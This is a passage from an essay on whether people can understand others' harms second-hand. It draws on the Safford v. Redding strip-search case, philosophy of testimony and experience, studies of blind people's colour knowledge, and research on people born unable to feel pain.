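At the Supreme Court hearing in April 2009, Justice Stephen Breyer asked why it was "a major thing" to tell a pupil to strip to her underwear, since children do that when they change for gym. Student Activism (2009), a blog by Angus Johnston, pointed out that he was asking about a milder, hypothetical search that stopped at the underwear, though many people thought he was comparing the whole search to changing for gym. Breyer had already called the search Savana described "a little extreme", and he said of the milder one, "I'm asking because I don't know."

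Asking is how people acquire second-hand understanding, and a judge who was sure of the answer would have been harder to teach, though a reader of the blog replied that a man who has to ask doesn't get it at all. Breyer's own experience seems to have misled him, because it was similar to the search but the wrong thing to compare it with. *Court Debates Strip Search of Student* (Liptak, 2009) reports that he recalled undressing for gym every day when he was 8, 10 or 12.

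Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that searching a bra was less outlandish than searching underpants. David Souter worried about pupils dying from drugs, and said he would "rather have the kid embarrassed" than have others dead. Antonin Scalia was astonished that the school banned black marker pens, until a lawyer told him that pupils sniff them. Breyer's uncertainty was harder to resolve than Scalia's ignorance, because Breyer knew what the hypothetical search consisted of but was unsure how bad it was.

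Ginsburg reminded Breyer that the officials had made Savana shake out her underwear, and she asked the school's lawyer why they had left Savana on a chair for two hours. Soon afterwards she told USA Today, in an interview that appears in ABC News' *Ginsburg*, that her colleagues "have never been a 13-year-old girl". She said a boy in a locker room might not mind people seeing his body, but a girl of that age may be embarrassed because she has developed a lot or not at all.

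Dahlia Lithwick, who covered the hearing for Slate, thought it was clear that the school would win. Two months later the Court ruled eight to one that the search was unlawful, and Breyer voted with the majority.

### What the majority relied on

Souter wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Safford Unified School District #1 et al. v. Redding* (2009). A search invades privacy under the Fourth Amendment only if it violates an expectation of privacy that the person actually had and that was reasonable. To show that Savana had expected privacy, Souter relied on her account of the search as "embarrassing, frightening, and humiliating". Her account couldn't establish that the expectation was reasonable, because she might have been unusually sensitive, so he turned to the experiences of other young people after similar searches.

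His main source was a brief that the National Association of Social Workers and four other professional bodies filed with the Court. It explains that young people start comparing their bodies at puberty and become easily embarrassed, and it describes how strip searches affected some of them. In one Pennsylvania case, school staff looking for marijuana searched seven adolescents. All seven developed symptoms of stress, and two had post-traumatic stress disorder. A 15-year-old girl in New York lost sleep, had to repeat a semester and gave up her plan to attend a college away from home.

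This evidence is scientifically weak. Seven pupils from one incident can't show how common such reactions are, and girls who sue are probably more distressed than those who don't. But the Court only needed to know whether Savana's reaction was unusual, and the cases are good enough evidence that it wasn't. Even the school district didn't deny that the search had upset her. People disagreed about how much her distress should count.

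Souter also answered Breyer's question about gym. In his words, "Changing for gym is getting ready for play", whereas a pupil who undresses for a search is responding to an accusation. The two differ in meaning even if the child takes off the same clothes. A man can understand this without having been a girl, and it probably helps if he has ever been wrongly suspected of something.

Souter held that officials may conduct a search this humiliating, but only if they have reason to suspect that the drugs are dangerous or that the pupil has hidden them in her underwear. Wilson had no reason to suspect either. He knew that he was looking for common painkillers, and nobody had told him that Savana kept pills in her underwear.

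Seven justices then gave the officials immunity because earlier courts had disagreed about school strip searches and the law had not been clear enough. Ginsburg and one of her male colleagues, John Paul Stevens, dissented on this point. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the school district itself was liable.

Clarence Thomas was the only justice who thought the search lawful, though he agreed with the majority about immunity. He mainly objected to judges second-guessing how schools keep order. He could have held this view while fully understanding how Savana felt, so a judge's vote is only a rough measure of how well the judge understood her experience.

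### Did the men need Ginsburg?

Seven male justices found the search unconstitutional, though none had ever been a 13-year-old girl. On one reading of the case, they learned what they needed from Savana's statement and the social workers' brief. If so, they resemble Plato's judge, who learns about injustice by studying it in other people.

Stevens is the clearest example of a justice who needed little persuading. In the 1985 case about the purse, eight years before Ginsburg joined the Court, he wrote that shocking strip searches have no place in schools. Souter may not have needed much persuading either. At the hearing he said he would rather have one child embarrassed than other children die, but he also said that an aspirin tablet is no danger to health. Together, these remarks come close to the reasoning of his opinion.

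On the other reading, the male justices needed a colleague who had been a girl. They had the brief and Savana's statement before the hearing, and some of them still seemed unsure why the search mattered. Ginsburg gave her explanation after the ruling, in an interview with Bazelon (2009), *The Place of Women on the Court*. She believed that many of the men had started from how they would have felt, and that a woman's presence makes people consider that a girl might feel differently.

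The majority opinion doesn't show whether Ginsburg's experience as a girl changed her colleagues' minds. Judges cite statements and studies, so Souter probably wouldn't have cited her girlhood even if it had changed his. The justices also discuss cases in private, and they may have asked naive questions at the hearing to test the lawyers, as judges often do. Most importantly, Ginsburg took part from beginning to end, so nobody knows how a court of nine men would have voted.

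The case shows that having been a girl wasn't enough to see the search as Ginsburg did. Both officials who carried it out were women, and so was Nancy Fiora, the magistrate judge who first ruled for the school. When a panel of three appeals judges upheld her ruling, the judge who sided with Savana was a man, Sidney Thomas. Ginsburg had no first-hand knowledge of a school strip search either, as far as anyone knows, but she remembered being a girl of that age and imagined the rest.

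If the men did learn from Ginsburg, they learned from what she told them, without having had her experience. So even the second reading leaves room for second-hand understanding, and it adds that a colleague objecting in person is harder to disregard than a brief. A justice can skim a brief, or read it and still picture his old changing room.

Statistical evidence suggests that women on a court influence the men. The Associated Press (2010) cites a 2008 paper by Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin, who found that panels of three judges were more likely to uphold a claim of sex discrimination if they included a woman. In the published version, *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010), they examined 13 areas of law and found a consistent difference between male and female judges only in sex discrimination. Men in these cases were about ten percentage points less likely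 than women to side with the person claiming discrimination, but they did so more often when a woman sat with them. The researchers think women may be giving their colleagues useful information. Ginsburg told Bazelon she was very doubtful about such studies, because they reminded her of the generalisations about women that she had fought as a lawyer.

Whatever the men learned in Savana's case didn't extend to every strip search. In a later case, the Court allowed jails to strip-search people arrested for minor offences (Oyez, 2011). Breyer dissented, joined by all three women then on the Court. He argued that when the offence involves neither drugs nor violence, such a search is unreasonable without some suspicion. The majority could have allowed the searches without thinking them harmless, because jails have security problems that schools don't. Still, Breyer had evidently come to take this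 kind of search seriously.

### Judges with daughters

Ginsburg also thought that a man could learn from his family. In 2003 Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who had once dismissed claims of sex discrimination as carrying little weight, surprised her with an opinion in which he upheld a right to family leave and criticised the stereotype that looking after a home is women's work. She told Bazelon that she attributed this partly to his daughter's divorce, after which he had become something of a father figure to his granddaughters.

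One chief justice is weak evidence, but Adam Glynn and Maya Sen tested the idea on 224 federal appeals court judges in *Identifying Judicial Empathy* (2015). They collected roughly 2,500 votes in cases about gender and compared judges who had the same number of children. Parents can't usually choose a child's sex, so which judges with two children have a daughter is largely a matter of luck, which makes the comparison something like an experiment. Comparing all judges with daughters to all judges without would also have compared large families with small ones, and judges with large families may be more conservative to begin with.

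Having at least one daughter raised the proportion of votes that judges cast in a feminist direction by about 7%. Among judges with only one child, the difference between having a daughter and having a son was about 16%. The effect came mostly from male judges appointed by Republican presidents. Perhaps they had more to learn, or perhaps the other judges already voted that way so often that having a daughter could change little.

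What a father learns from his daughter about women's lives is second-hand. If Glynn and Sen are right, living close to someone at risk can still affect how a judge decides cases about strangers, but the judges' votes don't show which of the four tasks a daughter helps with. A judge might notice discrimination he used to miss, or realise that it is worse than he thought. He might also have known all this already and started to care only when it could happen to his own child, which would mean he had gained a motive but no understanding.

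Comparing families of equal size also has a weakness. Some couples keep having children until they get a boy or a girl, and if such couples differ in their politics, the comparison won't entirely remove that difference. Ebonya Washington's *Female Socialization* (2008) reported a similar effect in Congress, where members with more daughters voted more liberally on women's issues, especially reproductive rights. But *Revisiting a Natural Experiment* (2023), by Donald Green and colleagues, extended the test to other periods and found little sign of the effect. Appeals judges aren't politicians seeking re-election, so this doesn't refute Glynn and Sen, but their result would be more convincing if it also appeared in other decades and other courts.

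### Do people who suffer an injustice know it better?

Ginsburg's remark about 13-year-old girls belongs to a larger dispute. Karl Marx and his followers held that workers are better placed than factory owners to see how capitalism works, and in the 1970s and 1980s feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock made a similar claim about women. Standpoint theory is the general claim that people at the bottom of a social order can come to understand it better than people at the top. A maid has to know her employer's moods and habits to keep her job, while the employer can get by without knowing much about the maid.

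In *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?*, Lidal Dror (2023) agrees that people who suffer an injustice often know more about it, because they come across it more often and have more reason to think about it. But he argues that this advantage depends on circumstances that could be different. An outsider who cared enough and listened for long enough could catch up.

Listening doesn't seem to give an outsider what-it-is-like knowledge, which is knowing how an experience feels to the person who has it. Dror argues that people don't need this knowledge to judge an injustice, because what matters morally is that someone is hurt and how much, and outsiders can find out both.

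An outsider can judge roughly how bad a harm is from how victims rank it and what it leads them to do, even if he doesn't feel it himself. Breyer knew that Savana was embarrassed, but he wanted to know how bad a milder search would be, and perhaps nobody can answer that without some idea of how it feels. Savana's statement gave him some evidence, since she ranked the search as the most humiliating experience she had ever had. A 13-year-old's worst humiliation might still be fairly mild, but the other cases in the social workers' brief include abandoned college plans, which people don't usually give up over something mild.

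This supports Dror only partly, because every justice had been humiliated at some time and so knew from experience what the word meant. The case can't show whether an agent that feels nothing could gauge Savana's distress from the same documents, or whether it should pass judgment at all.

Standpoint theorists have a better reply, which is that their view allows the advantage to be contingent. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), Alison Wylie rejects the idea that oppressed people automatically know better. She argues that people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically about their position, often with others who share it, so the two women who searched Savana are not a counterexample. The advantage depends on how a society is arranged, but it will keep appearing for as long as that arrangement lasts. Outsiders could catch up if they listened, but the arrangement gives them little reason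 to.

Listening also requires that somebody already has words for the harm. *Epistemic Injustice* (Miranda Fricker, 2007) describes how Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only give personal reasons for leaving, and the authorities turned her down. Wood then met other women with similar stories, and their group settled on the term "sexual harassment". Before that, a sympathetic official could have listened to one woman after another and taken each story for a private misfortune.

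Ginsburg told Bazelon that having women on the bench helped judges see earlier that sexual harassment violates civil rights law. Dror can reply that men now use the term "sexual harassment" as competently as women do, so they could acquire this knowledge too. That is true, but men learned it from people who had worked it out from their own experience.

The standpoint theorists' argument is therefore stronger about noticing a harm than about judging how serious it is once someone has described it. Judges rarely have to notice a harm themselves, because a case reaches them only after someone has complained. By the time Breyer asked about changing for gym, Savana had explained what was wrong with the search, and her mother had spent years in court making officials listen.

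## What people learn about war and colour from others' words

The philosopher Nancy Sherman has interviewed hundreds of veterans about the traumas of war but has never been to war herself. Karl Marlantes, who has, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might have to fight and for the politicians who might send them. If he succeeded, his readers now know something about what war is like, and Sherman must know a great deal. Yet it is also natural to say that she can't really know, because she wasn't there. The philosopher Yuri Cath thinks both reactions are partly right (*Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, 2018).

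### Mary's room

The usual argument that people can't learn such things from words comes from a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red, and he concluded that some truths are not physical. Philosophers still argue about that conclusion, but most accept that Mary learns something from the tomato, even though she had already learned everything she could from words.

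David Lewis, who rejected Jackson's conclusion, thought that Mary gains the ability to remember seeing red, imagine it and recognise it. He argued that lessons give people information, which is different from an ability, so no description of a skunk will teach you what one smells like. Lewis allowed that magic or some future neuroscience might put a brain into the right state without a skunk, but in normal circumstances you have to smell one.

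L. A. Paul applied the idea to whole lives in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She writes that a man who has always lived in a rich Western country and a poor woman who has never left her village in Ethiopia cannot know what it is like to be each other. Her best-known example is having a first child. Nobody knows what that is like until they do it, so Paul argues that they can't work out beforehand, even roughly, how good or bad it would be for them.

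The public's ratings in the thyroid cancer study suggest that the same isn't true of harms, and that people, including most doctors, can gauge a harm at least roughly without having suffered it. Those ratings were a little lower than the survivors', but people with no idea how bad the disease was would probably have been much further off.

### Gold, silver and bronze

Cath argues that someone who knows what it is like to go to war knows a true answer to the question "What is it like to go to war?", just as someone who knows where the best coffee is knows a true answer to the question "Where is the best coffee?" Such an answer identifies a way of feeling as a way it feels to go to war. People can learn answers from each other, and Sherman has learned many.

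But a true answer doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose Mary, still in her room, has a machine that shows her the brain of someone looking at a tomato. She could point to the right brain state and say, correctly, that *that* is how it feels to see red. She still wouldn't know what it is like, at least in the usual sense. Cath thinks she knows the right thing in the wrong way, because her knowledge isn't based on how any experience felt to her. He calls what she lacks a phenomenal way of knowing.

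He then distinguishes three grades of knowledge. At each grade, a person knows, of some feeling, that going to war can feel that way. The grades differ in how she acquired her concept of that feeling.

- Gold: her concept originated in attending directly to how her own experiences of going to war felt. Marlantes has this grade.
- Silver: her concept originated in attending directly to how other experiences of hers felt, which were distinct from going to war but similar in relevant ways. Cath's example is an ambulance officer who has dealt with badly injured, traumatised and sometimes violent people, and who learns from veterans which parts of this resemble war.
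- Bronze: she knows the same sort of truth in some way that isn't phenomenal. An example is a student who has read Marlantes and Sherman but has no similar experience to draw on.

The quality of silver knowledge depends on how similar the experiences are. Bronze knowledge can be more or less complete. A student who has read only about soldiers' guilt and shame knows less about war than one who has also read about their comradeship and their elation in combat.

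Words alone can give a reader only bronze-standard knowledge, but they can help her reach silver by telling her which of her memories to use and how to adjust them. Gold requires having had the experience herself. Cath thinks Paul's argument about parenthood depends on blurring these differences. Only parents have gold-standard knowledge of parenthood, but a rough estimate of how good or bad it would be doesn't seem to require gold. A childless woman who brought up her younger brothers may have enough silver-standard knowledge to make one.

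The cardiologist with a healthy heart and the justices who read Savana Redding's statement also have silver. Sherman presumably does too, since he must have been afraid at times and lost people. Hardly any adult has only bronze about war, so successful outsiders like these can't show what bronze would achieve alone.

Cath's later book, *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), adds that the grades are a rule of thumb. Someone who has often been in a room but can't form mental images may be worse at imagining it than someone who has only seen a photograph of it. Pain may be another exception. *Knowing what it is like and the three “Rs”* (Cath, 2024) discusses the philosopher Barbara Montero, who remembers that labour hurt but can't remember what it felt like, even though her concept of labour pain came from labour, as the gold grade requires. Ruttan and colleagues attributed the harshness of people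 who had got over a hardship to much the same gap in memory. Cath now prefers to measure this kind of knowledge by how well a person can imagine and recognise the experience, wherever those abilities came from.

Similar experiences can also mislead. At a 2017 Australian charity event where chief executives slept outside to raise money for the homeless, some of them put on virtual reality headsets that simulated homelessness. They knew that the simulation would end soon and that they could take the headset off, but homeless people have no such assurance. The philosopher Helen Ngo has warned that white people who experience a simulation of everyday racist slights may decide that the slights aren't so bad, because they lack the history that makes each one worse. Justice Breyer's memories of changing for gym seem to have misled him in the same way. Experiences like these could make people more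 confident without making them more accurate.

Cath accepts these dangers, but he doesn't think they excuse people from trying. If a man's wife has a disability that affects most of her day, he ought to find out something about what that is like for her, even though he will never know it as she does.

### Why telling is not enough

Most knowledge passes easily from one person to another. A layman can learn from a physicist that E = mc² by taking her word for it, even though he barely understands the equation and doesn't know the evidence. Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, argues that this works because the physicist, or a colleague she could send him to, can explain the evidence. Anyone who could follow the explanation would then know first-hand that the equation is true.

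Someone who has seen a red tomato can't pass on their knowledge of what red is like to Mary by describing it. That knowledge depends on how the tomato looks from the speaker's own point of view, and a description that anyone could understand leaves this out. Mary can still treat the speaker's words as evidence, as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles, and work out that they are true, but this doesn't give her the speaker's knowledge of what red is like.

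Faulkner thinks words can teach a listener more about an experience when the listener uses them to imagine the speaker's point of view. A man can imagine a friend playing Beethoven's Fifth on the harmonica without having witnessed it, because he remembers the friend, the tune and the sound of a harmonica. Mary can't imagine seeing colour in this way because she has no memories of colour. Faulkner therefore accepts something like Cath's silver grade, but he denies that bronze is knowledge of experience at all. He also denies that imagination gives a lower standard of knowledge than experience does.

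The dispute about bronze is mostly about what to call it, since both agree that a reader can learn truths about how war feels. The dispute about silver matters more, and Cath seems to be right. A listener who imagines someone else's experience has to fill it in from her own, which may differ. Faulkner could say that a listener who gets it wrong hasn't taken up the other person's point of view. But the listener may not be able to tell that she got it wrong, because imagining wrongly can feel just like imagining correctly.

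### Colour and sight for people born blind

Bronze knowledge is easiest to study in people who have no similar experience to draw on. People born blind are about as close to Mary as real people get, and they live among sighted people who talk all day about colours and how things look.

Philosophers were guessing at what blind people understand about colour long before anyone did experiments. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* recalls a blind man in the work of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Five centuries before Locke, the Andalusian philosopher Ibn Tufayl credited blind people with more understanding. In a passage that appears in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (2024), he imagines a clever boy, blind from birth, who learns his way around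 his city and knows colours only from what people tell him. If the boy gained his sight and walked through the town, he would find nothing that contradicted his beliefs, but he would now see the colours and be overjoyed.

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, tested how much blind people know about seeing. They recruited 25 adults who had been blind from birth and 22 sighted adults. Each participant rated 2,041 pairs of verbs, such as *peek* and *stare*, from 1 to 7 for similarity in meaning, which took six to eight hours over several weeks. For comparison, the researchers also pooled ratings from 266 other sighted people.

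If two groups rank the pairs in exactly the same order, their ratings have a correlation of 1. On verbs of seeing, the blind participants' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the comparison group's, and the sighted participants' at 0.84. On verbs for giving off light, such as *glow* and *flash*, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91. Blind people therefore agreed with sighted people about as closely as sighted people agreed with one another. Both groups separated quick looks like peeking and glancing from long ones like staring, and distinguished lights by how intense they are and whether they are steady.

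Bedny and colleagues suggest that blind people learn much of this by inference, though they didn't test how the learning happens. A blind woman who hears a friend complain that somebody stared at him all through lunch can work out that staring may last as long as lunch does. The researchers think it unlikely that the participants merely knew which words tend to occur together, partly because blind people also use such words sensibly in everyday life. In a 1985 study, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman asked a blind four-year-old to make it so that her mother couldn't see an object, and the girl hid it in her pocket.

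*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), by Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues, tested whether blind people can reason about colours. Twenty people born blind and twenty sighted people named the colours of familiar things. According to Barratt, who described the study for the British Psychological Society, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. The participants then rated how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match than two cars. They seemed to understand that a banana's colour depends on the kind of thing it is and that a stop sign's colour serves its purpose, whereas a car can be any colour its owner likes.

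The researchers also asked how likely two people were to do the same thing with an object, to rule out the possibility that participants simply assumed natural things are more uniform in every way. Both groups rated manufactured things higher than natural ones on this question. Finally, the researchers described objects from an imaginary island, which nobody could have heard about before, and blind and sighted people again gave much the same answers. Bedny's group found that blind people understood colour well, though their knowledge of which things are which colour was shaky. This is nearly the opposite of the common intuition, which Bedny describes in a release from the National Eye Institute (2021) and which goes back to Locke, that blind people can learn that marigolds are yellow but will miss any deeper understanding of colour.

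An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, on what animals look like, suggests the same thing. Sloat reports in *Scientists Discover How Blind People Know So Much About Appearances* that blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour, even though colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people mainly memorised descriptions, they should have known the colours best. Instead, they seem to infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, which is little help with its colour.

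Inference also fails when nothing else a person knows would settle the question. In the animal experiment, both groups knew that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be bigger than cows, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*. The same article mentions that blind people don't use colour to sort fruit and vegetables, even though most of them can name the colours. Bedny and colleagues suggest this is because a blind person who knows that strawberries are red can infer hardly anything useful from it.

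Other differences are more subtle. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, 18 blind and 18 sighted people judged what an observer could tell about somebody from near or far, in a brief or long look. Both groups knew that hair colour is easier to make out than eye colour, but the blind participants' answers about sight varied more. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that blind people, like sighted people, feel that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly.

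Blind people's knowledge of colour seems to be largely bronze, though it is still detailed enough to support new inferences. It could be silver if they translated colours into sounds or textures, as Locke's blind man did, but *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-scanning experiment that counts against this. When people judged how similar two colours were, the similarity showed up in a visual area of the brain in sighted people and in areas related to language in blind people.

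These results support the idea that people can understand harm second-hand, but the comparison has limits. Blind people have little use for most colour facts, so they may know less about colour than words could teach them. Someone who looks after veterans has good reason to learn what upsets them, and might learn more. But colours are rarely good or bad for anyone. A blind person can know that a blaze is more intense than a glow, and someone who has never felt terror or unease could likewise learn that terror is worse, but that wouldn't tell her how bad terror is. Similarly, Ibn Tufayl's boy was right about every colour in the city but didn't know how happy they would make him.

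### Learning why an act is wrong

Responding well to harm also takes some grasp of right and wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether people can get this from others. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills accepts that one person can learn from another *that* an act is wrong. But she thinks moral understanding, which is grasping *why* it is wrong, takes more than knowing that it is wrong and consists of six abilities.

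Suppose a man sets off firecrackers without warning next to the house of a neighbour who fought in a war. A friend tells Tom that this was wrong, because the bangs terrify the neighbour. The table lists Hills's six abilities and what Tom can get from his friend's word alone.

| Ability | Can hearsay supply it? |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why the act was wrong | It supplies the explanation, but Tom has to be able to follow it |
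| Explain in his own words why it was wrong | Partly, since repeating his friend's words isn't enough |
| Conclude from the reason that the act was wrong | Yes, for the firecrackers |
| Draw the right conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason | Not by itself |
| Give the right reason, when told that the act was wrong | Yes, for the firecrackers |
| Give the right reason in a similar case, when told that the act there was wrong | Not by itself |

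Tom can pass most of these tests on the firecrackers by remembering what he heard. The similar cases are harder because he has to work out the answers for himself. If the neighbour's employer plans an unannounced fire drill, Tom has to realise that the neighbour should be warned. He also has to realise that a thunderstorm would frighten the neighbour just as much, even though nobody would have wronged him.

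Faulkner compares such abilities to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns just by being told how. Unlike cycling, though, reasoning about right and wrong is something people can practise in conversation, and children do so every time a parent asks how they would like it if somebody did that to them. One remark won't teach Tom to judge new cases, but years of remarks, questions and corrections might. Blind people have managed something like this with colour, reaching sensible conclusions about objects they had never heard of and explaining why things have the colours they do.

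Another gap, which more practice in reasoning might not fill, is between grasping moral reasons and being moved by them. Hills describes an extremist called Ron, who sees nothing generally wrong with killing but thinks it a grave sin to kill a fellow Jew. He would like to kill a woman called Tamara, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing and his rabbi has told him that killing her would be wrong. Hills concludes that Ron lacks moral understanding. Faulkner replies that Ron could acquire all the right abilities to reason and still hold back only because the rabbi said so. In his view, moral understanding must include being moved by the reasons one grasps. None of Hills's six abilities requires this, which makes her list attractive to people who defend the moral competence of agents without feelings.

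In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa argues that Hills's list is too narrow and that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. People exercise it by reasoning, but often also by feeling. A dinner guest may wince at a joke and know that it was cruel well before he can explain why. Sliwa thinks his wince already shows some understanding, while on Hills's account he doesn't fully understand until he can give the explanation. Sliwa also objects that Hills can't account for how much people come to understand about right and wrong from their own experience.

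Sliwa's account helps the vulnerability-based view more than Hills's does. If feelings are one of the ordinary ways of finding out that an act is wrong, someone whose feelings are missing or blunted will find out less often, or later. But Sliwa doesn't make feeling the only way, and has also defended taking moral advice. A guest who didn't wince at the joke could still learn that it was cruel by seeing the victim's face or by asking a friend on the way home, though he would be slower to learn it, which might matter at dinner.

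### A housing officer reads a soldier's memoir

The four tasks require different things of Cath's grades. Suppose a housing officer reads a memoir by a soldier who is ashamed of some of what he did in the war and badly misses the men he did it with. The next day she meets a veteran who has turned down two quiet flats and won't say why.

Even if her knowledge of war is only bronze, it may be enough for her to notice that he might be lonely, because she has read in the book that some soldiers miss the company more than they dread the memories. If she had read only about shame and nightmares, she might have offered him somewhere even quieter. More complete bronze knowledge would help her more here than a little silver knowledge.

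With bronze, she can partly judge how bad his trouble is. She reads in the memoir that coming home was worse for its writer than the fighting, and she can see what it led him to do. She therefore knows which was worse and some of the consequences, which is roughly what the Supreme Court had from Savana Redding. If she once left a close religious community and lost everyone she knew, she also has silver, and a better idea of how bad the worst of it might be. Gold would normally be better still, but if she had served in a war herself and got over it, she might think he was exaggerating.

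No grade of understanding is enough to move a reader to act. The formerly unemployed people in Ruttan and colleagues' study had gold-grade understanding of unemployment, and it didn't make them any kinder to the man who gave up looking for work. If a reader already cares about the people who come to her office, the memoir gives her a reason to keep the veteran's file open, and she may do more for him with only a bronze grade than the people in the study would.

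To fit her response to him, the housing officer needs knowledge that even gold doesn't include. Cath points out that a woman who enjoys caving may know exactly what it is like for her and still have no idea what it is like for a friend with claustrophobia. Similarly, the officer could know how war felt to the author, or to herself, and be wrong about the man across the desk. He may want a flat above a noisy pub, and she will only find out by asking him and believing his answer.

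## People born unable to feel pain

People born blind can learn a lot about colour from others, but a helper has to understand how bad a harm is. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they grow up among parents, classmates and doctors who often talk about it. If people with this condition judge others' injuries as well as anyone else does, words and observation can substitute for first-hand experience of at least this harm. If they judge them less well, their mistakes may show what feeling pain contributes to that judgement.

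### A nail through the shoe

Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes a boy in Newfoundland who couldn't get his shoe off because a nail had gone through the sole and into his foot. He hadn't noticed because he had congenital insensitivity to pain, an inherited condition in which a person is born unable to feel pain anywhere in the body. Faults in more than 20 genes can cause a loss of pain, according to *Oral Rehabilitation in Patient With Hereditary Sensory and Autonomic Neuropathy*. The boy's form, which fewer than 30 people in the world were known to have, disables a channel on the nerve endings that sense pain.

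People born unable to feel pain can often still feel other sensations. MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain* explains that they can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold, but don't sense that a drink is burning their tongue. Doctors have no agreed criteria for diagnosing the condition. According to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, they apply a stimulus that most people would find hard to bear and see whether the patient pulls away.

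The condition is dangerous. Small children with it bite their own fingers and mouths, and the boy from Newfoundland broke a bone in his foot at age three and kept walking on it. Geoffrey Woods, a geneticist who studied patients in northern Pakistan, heard of a boy who entertained people by sticking knives in his arms. The boy died jumping off a roof before Woods could see him.

So these people can be harmed, and they are more exposed to injury than the rest of us because they don't feel pain when something is injuring them. That makes them more vulnerable than most by Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition. If exposure to harm makes people good at responding to it, those who can't feel pain should do at least as well as everyone else, but if that ability depends on feeling, they should do worse, at least where the harm is physical pain.

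People born unable to feel pain learn how others expect them to behave. According to Scientific American, they want to be normal, so they pretend that a fall hurts. To pretend convincingly, they have to know which falls would hurt other people and how much fuss to make about each.

### Words, faces and falls

The hero of Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain* (1997) is born unable to feel pain and becomes a skilled but unfeeling surgeon. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested whether 12 real patients with the condition are also unfeeling towards others. According to *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, the researchers first checked the diagnosis with long pinpricks, hard pressure, pinching, and temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius on the face and all four limbs. None of the patients grimaced, pulled away or showed any discomfort.

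The patients and a comparison group then judged other people's pain in three ways. They read about events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt someone else. The two groups' ratings did not differ. They also looked at the faces of people in pain, and the patients inferred pain about as readily as the comparison group did.

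The last task used clips of accidents from Stupidvideos.com. A skateboarder lands on his back, a gymnast drops from the horizontal bar, and a woman falls forward on a treadmill. Viewers couldn't see the injured person's face or hear a cry. Here the patients rated the pain significantly lower than the comparison group did, again on a scale from 1 to 10, and had a weaker emotional reaction. They also differed more from one another.

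The written descriptions are the easiest to get right without understanding much. Patients hear that dentists' drills hurt, and can remember this the way a blind person can remember that bananas are yellow. They can also learn what a grimace means by noticing when people make one. But probably nobody had told the patients how much it hurts to fall on a treadmill, so they had to work it out from the speed, the surface and the part of the body that hit it. People born blind reasoned well about the colours of objects they had never heard of, but the pain-insensitive patients, as a group, did less well with unfamiliar injuries.

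One reason may be that their own experience misleads them. Someone who feels no pain may have fallen out of trees and off bicycles without it hurting. If he starts from his own falls when he watches the gymnast, he will underestimate the pain. A blind person has no such misleading memories of colour, and an agent that had never fallen would not make this particular mistake. The three tasks can't separate this explanation from the simpler one that the patients had no memories of pain to draw on.

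The patients' ratings were also low only compared with other viewers' ratings, since nobody knows how much the gymnast was hurt. The other viewers may have exaggerated, because healthy people overestimate many harms they have only imagined. But Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues found that pain seems to be an exception, which is some reason to think that the other viewers didn't exaggerate and that the patients did underestimate the gymnast's pain.

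Danziger and his colleagues found a likely reason why some patients did better than others. Everyone had filled in a questionnaire about how readily they feel what other people feel, and the two groups scored about the same. Patients with higher scores gave higher pain ratings for both the faces and the silent accidents, but in the comparison group the scores didn't predict the ratings.

The researchers' explanation is that a person who has felt pain can draw on that experience when he sees an injury, even if he isn't especially sympathetic. Someone who has never felt pain has to estimate it by imagination, and sympathetic people are better at this or more willing to try. So a patient with enough empathy can fully recognise another person's pain, while one with too little may greatly underestimate it.

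This finding comes from only 12 patients. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size can detect only strong relationships and tends to exaggerate them. The comparison group's ratings of the accidents also varied less than the patients' ratings, which left less variation for their empathy scores to predict.

If the finding is right, both sides of the dispute can use it. Defenders of second-hand understanding can point out that people who had never felt pain judged it normally from words and faces, and that the most empathetic among them gave higher ratings to silent injuries too. Defenders of the vulnerability-based account can reply that affective empathy helped these patients, and that a being with no feelings would lack it. On this evidence, a person doesn't need to have felt pain to judge it well, but may need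 to be affected by other people's feelings.

The patients watching the silent clips also couldn't ask whether the people in them were hurt, as they could if they saw a skateboarder fall in ordinary life. Asking is the best tool for anyone who relies on second-hand understanding, but it doesn't always work. A nurse who had never felt pain might look after an unconscious man who can't answer, or an old farmer who won't because he thinks it weak to complain. She would have to watch for signs such as a raised pulse or an arm held too still. She could also learn that she tends to underestimate pain and correct for it, though ratings by the patients in the study varied so much that one correction wouldn't suit everyone with her condition.

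### Pain areas in people without pain

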